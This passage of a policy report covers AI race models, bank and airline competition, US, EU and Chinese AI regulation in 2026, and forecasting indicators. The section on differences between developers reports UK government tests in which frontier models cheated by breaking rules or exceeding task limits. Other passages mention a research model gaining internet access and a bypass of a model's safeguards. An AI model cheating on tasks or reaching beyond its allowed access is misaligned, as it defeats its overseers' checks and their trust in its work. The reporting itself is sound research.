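The 75% for three labs is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research, so the absolute numbers are not forecasts. In the model, the third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk and the fourth adds six. The fifth adds none, because the labs already spend as much as they can on research. The compute estimates for the five large labs gave an effective number of 4.5, which is in the flat part of this curve. If the model is roughly right, the number of labs would start to affect risk only if the industry shrank to about three.

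Other features of the race matter at least as much as the number of labs. Halving κ, so that arriving first matters less, lowers the risk with three labs to 49%, slightly below the risk with two. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead. However many labs there were, they would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group, and the risk would be about 6%. Real open releases come late and leave out a lot of research, so they would reduce the risk much less.

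*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. In the model, above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this is because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. The effect of giving each firm more resources also reverses at this critical number. With few firms, extra compute can be used to increase safety, so restricting compute could backfire.

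The number of firms may not determine whether they race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. In the model, the risk of disaster rises as the leading firm's capability moves further ahead of safety research. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. In between, either outcome is stable, so with the same incentives, two firms could race or wait for safety research to catch up, depending on what each expects the other to do.

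An experiment supports the idea that people respond to their rivals' behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis covered 338 people.

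Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did participants' general attitudes to risk. But in the fullest analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker, because race position had a statistically significant main effect in only one of the two fullest analyses. These results were also exploratory rather than planned in advance. Every race had two players, so the experiment cannot show the effect of adding a third.

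### Banks and airlines

The debate about competition and risk has run longest in banking. Deposit insurance protects savers when a bank fails, so they have little reason to watch what the bank does with their money. A bank's main reason for caution may then be its charter value, the value of the future profits it would lose by failing.

Suppose a bank's future profits are worth $100 million, and a riskier set of loans would earn its owners an extra $3 million but add a 5% chance of failure. The expected loss is $5 million, so the owners refuse. If competition reduces the future profits to $40 million, the expected loss is $2 million and the owners accept.

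Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether this explains why deposit insurance worked well for decades before serious problems began to appear in the early 1980s. The data cover 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 (described in Keeley 1988, a working paper with the same title). Banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

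*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) reviewed the later evidence and called it mixed. It also described how competition can make banks safer. Banks with little competition charge higher interest, so borrowers have to take bigger risks to repay their loans, and more of those loans go bad. In 2010, David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two effects in a model and found a U-shaped relation between the number of banks and their risk of failure. In the model, adding competitors to a highly concentrated market first makes banks safer, then makes them riskier as shrinking profit margins leave less to cover bad loans.

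Part of the disagreement comes from poor measurement. *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal, 2006) points out that most studies had a good measure of risk or a good measure of competition, but not both. Banks can also become more cautious but less safe. In the model of *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, competition can make banks choose safer loans because they are closer to failure, yet more of them fail because their margins are thinner.

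The best-known evidence on airlines, Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. More competitors can reduce profits, but so can a recession or expensive fuel. Rose's result is therefore a better reason to track whether companies are short of money than to track how many companies there are.

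Of these arguments, the charter-value argument probably applies best to AI. A developer that expects large profits has a lot to lose from a scandal or a forced shutdown, and competition that reduces those profits weakens its reason to be careful. Boyd and de Nicoló's argument depends on borrowers, and AI developers have no obvious equivalent. The downward part of the U may therefore not apply to them.

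Airlines and banks also differ from AI in ways that make their records look reassuring. Both had regulators throughout, and an airline that crashes a plane suffers much of the damage itself, whereas the damage from an AI catastrophe could fall mostly on people outside the company.

### Differences between AI developers

If the number of competitors largely determined caution, companies in the same market should behave fairly similarly. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute allow a rough comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute counted a model as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the limits of its task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs of each model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. These rates are lower bounds because an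 automated monitor read the transcripts and may have missed some cases. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is less likely to be chance, but it is only five percentage points. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that training techniques substantially shape cheating, and that capability alone does not explain it.

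The two companies' rates are fairly close, as they would be if competition pushed both towards the same level of caution. But similar training methods could also explain this, and two companies are too few to tell these explanations apart. If training techniques matter as much as the institute thinks, a company could reduce cheating even if the number of its rivals stayed the same.

Comparing companies on a single date also can't show whether competition makes the whole industry less careful. If a new rival led every company to rush its training and raised every cheating rate by a fifth, GPT-5.4's rate would rise to about 17% and Claude Opus 4.7's to about 11%, but the ratio between them would stay the same. To detect the change, researchers would have to run the same tests for years while the number of competitors changed, and separate the effect of competition from the effect of better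 training. Nobody yet knows how the number of developers affects the average rate of cheating, and the number of developers can't show which company's models will cheat more.

Cheating is also only a partial measure of a company's caution. A careful company could find that its model cheats and withhold it from customers, and a model that a careless company released without testing could happen to behave well. Decisions to delay or stop development are more direct evidence of caution.

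### Whether rivals can slow down

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. A leading company can therefore pause some of its work in a competitive market, at least briefly and after a specific failure.

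Such pauses probably do little to a company's competitive position. If the top Arena rating kept rising at the pace it did until March 2026, an 11-day pause would set a company back less than three points, while a six-month pause would lose the leader its place. OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't prevent short pauses, but weak evidence about long ones.

If one lab slows down, whether its rivals do too depends partly on how many there are. In Gan's model, when one of N labs slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab would have anyway. With two labs any prize is enough, but with three it has to be more than three times that value, and with five more than 15 times. Below that level, the others speed up. A large step by one of three labs does slow its rivals, which cut research from 50% of compute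 to 35%. But this lowers the risk only from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. They find that if a firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Such a commitment is hard to make credible when companies keep their best models internal. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing may in turn encourage this secrecy.

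Many people inside the companies seem to doubt that voluntary restraint is enough. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. By late September it had over 1,300 signatures, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all expressed support for pacing.

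The letter shows that many insiders would accept slower progress if rivals slowed down too. It does not show that any company would slow down first, and signing it required nothing of the companies. In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, does not limit how fast they develop AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that leading developers' voluntary measures work in the long term.

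A sustained slowdown by one leading company would test the models. The claim that competition forces companies to race would look much weaker if the company's rivals also slowed without a law requiring it, and stronger if they sped up and took its customers.

### Safer races and concentrated power

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number. But in their model, any working AI is a success for the winner, whatever the winner then does with it. With a single developer there would be no race, but customers would have no competitor to switch to, and no independent lab would have the expertise to expose the developer's mistakes. The developer's leaders, or a government that controlled them, could use the most capable AI against everyone else.

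A simple calculation combines the two dangers. Let D be the chance of a disaster caused by racing, and A the chance that somebody abuses concentrated power if there is no disaster. The chance of avoiding both is

(1 − D)(1 − A)

In Gan's figures, a merger that reduces three labs to two raises 1 − D from 0.25 to 0.47. If A is 10% with three labs, the merger helps as long as A stays below about 52% with two. Going from five labs to four leaves D at 81%, so any increase in A makes that merger harmful. The calculation assumes that abuse of power is as bad as a catastrophe, and nobody has good estimates of A. Still, in these figures the case for mergers is weakest at about the current number of large labs.

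The number of companies also doesn't fully measure how widely power is spread. Five developers under one government can check one another's commercial power, but that government could give orders to all of them. The effective number of countries releasing frontier models, about two and a half in 2025, is a better guide to the risk of state abuse than the number of companies.

A speed limit shared by all companies could slow the race without removing any of them. In Gan's model, it lowers the risk to about 6%, far below the risk with two unrestrained labs, but delays the labs by more than four years. If the limit could delay them by only 12 months, the risk would be 47%. A limit could also harm competition. Meetings to agree on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect existing companies and their profits.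 Whoever enforced the limit would also gain power over which companies could develop the strongest AI.

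## Laws and regulatory regimes

Any limit on how fast companies develop AI would need a government to keep it in place for years. Since 2022, governments have revoked, postponed or reversed several of the main measures on advanced AI, one of which lasted only 18 days. The law may therefore be a less dependable slow indicator than legislatures' reputation for slowness suggests.

### Institutions, statutes and executive rules

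Legal institutions, statutes and executive rules change at different speeds. Institutions are the courts, legislatures and agencies, and the division of authority among them. Statutes are laws that a legislature passes. Executive rules are orders, regulations and directives that a president, ministry or agency can issue and withdraw without a legislative vote.

| Place | Measure | Layer | Start | Later history |
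|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Export controls on AI chips | Executive | October 2022 | In force, with several major revisions |
| US | Executive Order 14110 on safe AI | Executive | 30 October 2023 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| US | AI Diffusion Rule on chips and models | Executive | January 2025 | Commerce Department dropped it on 13 May 2025 |
| US | Order against state AI laws | Executive | 11 December 2025 | In force |
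| US | Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI | Executive | 2 June 2026 | In force |
| US | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Executive | 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department withdrew them on 30 June 2026 |
| California | Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | Statute | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York | RAISE Act | Statute | Governor signed it in December 2025 | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
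| EU | AI Act | Statute | 1 August 2024 | EU amended it on 27 July 2026 |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms | Executive | 1 March 2022 | In force |
| China | Rules on synthetic media | Executive | 10 January 2023 | In force |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI | Executive | 15 August 2023 | In force |
| China | Rules on labelling AI content | Executive | 1 September 2025 | In force |
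| China | Cybersecurity Law | Statute | June 2017 | Amendment covering AI took effect on 1 January 2026 |

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). No administration has abandoned that policy, so it can look slow-moving, but its details have changed repeatedly. The Biden administration broadened the rules in October 2023 and added the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped four months later. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips and began judging each application separately, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

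The latest revision took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres abroad now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Earlier controls did not cover this rented compute. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. Counting only these major changes, the average gap between revisions was just under ten months.

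A rule can also stay in the regulations after officials stop applying it. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the Diffusion Rule would have put most countries in a middle tier with caps on chip imports and restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Commerce Department scrapped it 48 hours before companies had to comply, according to Kharon, but Miller & Chevalier (2026) found a year later that the department had not formally removed it from the regulations. The rule's lifetime was therefore zero days if measured by how long it was applied, four months by how long officials supported it, and more than 16 months by how long its text stayed in the regulations.

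Authority over AI has moved among government institutions, even though the institutions themselves seem steadier. The Commerce Department and the federal courts will almost certainly exist in ten years, but a list of agencies would not show these shifts in authority. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave new models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, for testing. The June 2026 order instead had the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models need special attention. The Commerce Department's export office issued the November chip rule, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

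### How long measures last

Looking only at the measures that have ended gives a misleading picture of how long executive rules last, because it leaves out every rule still in force. By early December 2026 the chip controls had lasted 50 months, but their full lifetime could be 51 months or 30 years. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that it gives only a minimum lifetime.

| American executive measure | Lifetime in months | Status |
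|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 14.7 | Ended |
| AI Diffusion Rule, to the May 2025 announcement | 4.0 | Ended |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | 0.6 | Ended |
| Chip export controls | At least 50.0 | In force |
| Order against state AI laws | At least 11.8 | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 | At least 6.1 | In force |

The three ended measures lasted 6.4 months on average. A better estimate uses the time that all six have been in force. If every measure has the same chance of ending in any month, then

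average lifetime ≈ total months in force / number of endings = 87.2 / 3 ≈ 29 months

At that rate, half of all measures would end within about 20 months. But the chip controls account for more than half of the total, and without them the estimate falls to 12 months, so six measures give only a rough range. The assumption that all measures are equally likely to end is also doubtful, because an emergency directive about two products is very different from a four-year-old trade policy.

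None of the frontier AI statutes in the table has ended. The EU's AI Act had been in force for 28 months and California's law for 11, a combined 39 months. If such statutes lasted only 13 months on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no repeals in that time (e^(−39/13) ≈ 0.05). It is therefore too early to conclude from these data that statutes outlive executive rules.

The better reason to expect statutes to last is that amending them requires a lengthy procedure. The European Commission proposed its amendment to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June, so companies had more than seven months' notice. An executive order can be revoked much faster, as when Donald Trump revoked Executive Order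 14110 with one signature on the day he took office.

China is an exception to the idea that executive rules are short-lived. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued the measures on generative AI without a vote in the legislature and called them "interim", but they have been in force for almost 40 months, longer than the EU's AI Act. Executive rules may be short-lived mainly in countries where control of the executive changes hands. If so, knowing whether a rule is a statute or an executive rule will help predict how long it lasts more in the United States than in China.

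### What the EU postponed

The National Law Review calls the 2026 amendment the first substantive change to the AI Act. The amendment postponed the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI that helps choose job applicants or assess credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

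One reason for the delay was that the technical standards did not exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Anyone tracking those drafts in 2025 had good reason to doubt the August 2026 date, even though the text of the law had not changed.

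The amendment to the EU AI Act adds new prohibited practices and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the amendment is more cosmetic than real and mostly provides extra time. That seems right for the companies waiting to learn what high-risk duties will involve, but not for these other changes.

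The EU AI Act's rules for frontier developers took effect on schedule. The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine those models' developers in August 2026. An index that recorded only "AI Act delayed" would be wrong about the part of the law that matters most for advanced AI.

### The release controls of 2026

American policy on frontier models changed more in the summer of 2026 than in the previous three years, though Congress passed no law to change it. The trigger was Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, announced in April.

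On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and it lets the NSA director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars the use of that part of the order to create mandatory licensing.

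Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow, that other public models could do the same things, and that applying this standard to all developers would halt nearly all frontier releases.

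The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Bove reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

By then OpenAI had also limited a release. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, had asked it to restrict GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

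Three people who followed these events with different sources would have ended up with different records:

| Date in 2026 | Reads federal statutes | Also reads published orders | Also follows what happens to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | No AI-specific power to block a release | Same | No release blocked |
| 3 June | No change | Voluntary review planned, licensing ruled out | Same, and still no release blocked |
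| 13 June | No change | No change | Government has forced two models offline |
| 27 June | No change | No change | GPT-5.6 limited as well |
| 9 July | No change | No change | Both restrictions over, after official approval |

Someone who tracked only statutes would have recorded no change all summer. A very thorough reader might have noticed that export-control law already gave the Commerce Department wide powers, but would have had to guess that the department would use them to take a chatbot away from American customers. Reading the orders as well would have made the forecast worse in one respect, because the order of 2 June seemed to rule out such a move.

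### Whether this was licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto" licensing. He argues that the government now decides which standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them. OpenAI agreed to the request, but only two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion as Conner on 26 June, so the label is not simply a partisan attack.

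Just Security argued that mandatory licensing would need a statute, that the June order invoked none, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it without one. That may be correct for a formal permit system, but courts offer less protection against a control that the government lifts after 18 days or a request that a company accepts, because they need a case and time to hear it.

"Licensing in practice" fairly describes how the government treated two companies in June and July. It is much harder to tell whether a lasting system exists. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers or even who has access to it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses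 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

A developer could settle much of the argument over whether the framework is voluntary or a form of licensing by releasing a covered model against the government's wishes. If the company faced no consequences, the framework would be voluntary. The licensing view would be much stronger if the government blocked the release, or if the published framework turned out to require companies to wait for approval. Releasing an open model would not test this, because the framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

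### Coding a regime so that it can be tracked

A useful record of a legal regime needs to separate written rules from practice and to describe features that matter for frontier AI. Four are enough to capture most of the changes since 2022:

1. Power to block a release. Score 0 if no official can do it, 1 if a court can, 2 if officials can order a model's withdrawal, and 3 if every release needs prior approval.
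2. Disclosure. Score 0 for none, 1 for published safety documents, 2 if developers also report incidents or give regulators confidential documents, and 3 if the government also gets the model before release.
3. Trigger. Record the type instead of a score: training compute, revenue, a capability test or an official's judgement.
4. Enforcement capacity. Score 0 if no body can impose penalties, 1 if one can, and 2 if it has used that power on a frontier developer.

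Applied to the federal United States and the EU at the start of December 2026, the scheme gives:

| Feature | US, written AI rules | US, practice in 2026 | EU, written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block | 0: the order rules out licensing | 2, and 3 for GPT-5.6's broad launch | 2: the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| Disclosure | 0: sharing models is voluntary | 3 for at least Anthropic and OpenAI | 2: technical documents and serious incidents |
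| Trigger | Classified test of hacking ability | Officials' judgement | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Enforcement | 0 | 2: export controls on Anthropic | 1: fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The EU has no practice column because the Commission's enforcement powers over these models were only four months old. Before August 2026, the EU's scores for blocking and enforcement would both have been 0. They rose on a date the EU had published two years earlier, whereas the American scores for practice rose overnight on 12 June.

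California and New York should have their own rows, because adding state scores to the federal ones would produce a number for "American regulation" that doesn't correspond to any actual regime. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no one the power to block a release, so it scores 0, 2 and 1.

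The trigger for a legal duty needs tracking because lawmakers may keep the duty but change whom it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises lawmakers to plan for replacing a metric as well as updating its value. Training compute is already a poor measure of capability, so lawmakers will quite likely switch from compute to another trigger in the next few years.

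Two people should code each regime separately, and raw agreement will flatter them. Suppose each records a change in 10% of months. By chance alone they would agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of months, mostly by both writing "no change". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree in 90% of months, κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, which is mediocre on a scale where 1 is perfect. When coders track something that rarely changes, they need very high raw agreement before anyone should trust their record.

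### What existing datasets measure

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, tags documents by the risks and strategies they cover. Its record of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), has tags for nine risk factors and 22 governance strategies. These tags describe the document, so they would be the same whether or not the order was in force. They are useful for tracking which ideas lawmakers are writing down, but they don't cover a law's effects, such as Anthropic having to switch off a model.

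Digital Policy Alert is a dataset of policy events. Its entry *Commerce Department terminated export controls* lists the June episode as an executive-branch export ban that took effect on 12 June and was revoked on 30 June. The entry files the ban under international trade, so a researcher who searched only for AI safety rules could miss it. The limit on GPT-5.6 is even harder for such a dataset to capture, because the government requested it without issuing a legal instrument.

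Event records like Digital Policy Alert's are the best starting point for tracking the regulation of frontier AI, though someone would have to add informal requests from company announcements and news reports. Broader indices measure other things. Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index counts laws that mention AI, so a minor law on chatbots counts as much as the EU's AI Act. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index rates how well prepared governments are to use AI themselves. A country could score highly on both without any power to inspect a frontier model.

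### Whether written rules predict conduct

The absence of a law has been a poor guide to whether governments can examine AI models. NIST gained access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI through agreements that no law required. Later, in the weeks before launch, Anthropic worked with the American government and the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards, although no federal statute required it to.

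Statutes may matter more for companies that don't want to cooperate. These are the companies of most concern, and voluntary access provides little information about them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the NIST agreements left out some frontier companies and did not make test results public. It also warns that the new voluntary framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

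Direct orders backed by penalties change conduct, at least among large companies. Anthropic disabled its models on the day it received the letter, while publicly disagreeing with it. The chip controls have kept China's share of compute low, but smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. A rule predicts behaviour better when it is aimed at a few well-known companies than when thousands of traders can evade it.

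There is hardly any evidence yet on compliance with the newer frontier laws, but their start dates allow some useful tests. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could impose fines, so researchers can compare what developers disclosed before and after fines became possible in August 2026. If disclosure improved only after that, enforcement capacity would deserve more weight than the written duty. If disclosure barely changed, either companies were already complying or they doubted they would be fined, and inspecting the documents would help show which.

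New York's law, which requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, offers another test. A sharp drop in the typical delay between discovering and reporting an incident after the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 would suggest that it changed behaviour. Because the same few companies fall under both laws, the comparison would have to be between delays before and after that date, and a new company policy could also affect them. Still, a drop from two weeks to three days would be hard to explain without the law.

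### Scheduled dates and the 2026 elections

Several of the biggest legal changes came on or just before a scheduled date. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the Biden order and did so on inauguration day. The Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply, and the EU's delay took effect six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. Opponents push hardest as a deadline approaches, and missing preparations become obvious. Forecasters should therefore assign a higher probability of change near such dates than the average lifetime of a rule would suggest. They should still leave some probability for other days, because some changes, such as the export controls on Anthropic, are not tied to a scheduled date.

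The November 2026 midterm elections were one such date. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to lead the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, says strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

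Oversight might change the American scores sooner than legislation, and without changing any rule, because a committee that obtained the unpublished framework could show whether releases really need approval. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Such a law would raise the written score for blocking from 0 to 2 and make the power harder to use arbitrarily.

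The state laws face the opposite risk. Republicans in Congress failed to pass a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, and Trump then ordered federal agencies to act against such laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules on AI development, according to Reason (2026). A Democratic Congress is less likely to override them without getting something in return, but it could accept a national standard that replaces the state laws. A single vote could then end California's and New York's rules, even if federal oversight became stronger.

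## Choosing a small set of indicators and reading it

Chip supply, compute ownership, developer counts and legal powers each have several possible indicators, and nobody can follow all of them closely. Adding indicators doesn't necessarily help, either. In the forecasts of political instability, a model with three inputs did at least as well as one with eleven. Choosing a few requires a clear idea of which decisions they should inform, and earlier lists of important variables were mostly drawn up without one.

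### Earlier lists of variables

Kokotajlo and Nabeshima's *Poll* (January 2021) asked readers of the forum LessWrong which variables matter most for predicting and influencing how AI goes. It also asked for ways to measure each variable and let readers vote on its importance. The most popular of the 28 answers was the "alignment tax", the extra difficulty of building an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one. Others included whether one organisation or many will control the most powerful systems, and how widely people will see AI as a serious danger.

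Few of the answers came with a measurement. Many described conditions in a future "critical period", so nobody could take a reading in 2021 or for years afterwards. Steven Byrnes suggested tracking whether advanced AI will need unusual hardware. Kokotajlo replied that this was too predictable and offered to bet that custom hardware would give less than a tenfold speed-up. His objection is a useful test for choosing indicators, because a reading that everyone already expects won't change anyone's forecast.

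Four years later, in *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, Newman (2025) described a fast and a slow path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can cheaply replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. Newman listed signs to watch for in 2025 and 2026. The fast path required continued progress in reasoning, AI agents that work in practice, rapid growth in computing infrastructure and several major breakthroughs.

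Naming rival paths was an improvement because it made clear what each sign would be evidence for. But Newman did not estimate how likely each sign was on each path. Rapid growth in computing infrastructure, for example, was likely on both paths over those two years, so it should have changed few people's minds.

Long lists are also hard to keep current. CFG, a European think tank, started its AI scenarios from 25 parameters and had to revise the scenarios repeatedly between August 2024 and April 2025 as the technology changed.

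### Two hypotheses and a date

The first step is to write down two hypotheses that cannot both be true, with a date by which one of them will have failed. Their wording matters a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. An indicator of "when AGI arrives" could therefore be off by 69 years just because two readers defined AGI differently.

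The AI Futures Project uses a narrower milestone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. That gives a workable pair:

- Early: at least one company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.
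- Late: no company does.

Outsiders can't observe what a company would rather do, so anyone using this pair also has to decide in advance who will judge the result. An outside evaluator with access to the companies would be a reasonable choice.

Questions about governance need their own pairs. One such question is whether the US government will have a legal power to block dangerous releases at the end of 2028. The number of new AI bills would be useful evidence for that question but nearly useless for the one about AI researchers.

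### How far one reading should move a forecast

The next step is to estimate how probable each possible reading is under each hypothesis. The likelihood ratio then updates the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(reading | early) / P(reading | late)

Suppose a forecaster starts from even odds, 1 to 1, and sees a reading that is three times as likely under the early hypothesis. The odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. A second reading with the same ratio, from an independent indicator, raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second indicator only repeats the first, its reading is certain under both hypotheses once the first is known, so its ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 75%.

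Most real indicators partly overlap. Suppose each indicator reads high with probability 0.75 under the early hypothesis and 0.25 under the late one, but half the time the second indicator copies the first. After one high reading, the chance of another is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 if the early hypothesis is true, and 0.625 if the late one is. The ratio is 1.4, so a second high reading raises the forecast from 75% to 81%, instead of the 90% it would reach if the indicators were independent.

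The AI Futures Project's November forecasts show how easily evidence can overlap. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends, including the recent pace of progress and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Nearly all of them pointed to a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's experience turned out to be unusual, those forecasts would probably all be too early.

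People can also agree on the ratios and still disagree about the conclusion. A forecaster who starts at 20% and sees the same two independent readings ends up at 69%, not 90%. Publishing the ratios is therefore more useful than publishing only the final forecast, since readers can apply them to their own starting odds.

Sometimes a reading is improbable under every hypothesis on the list. METR's findings led Lifland and colleagues to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They responded partly by keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

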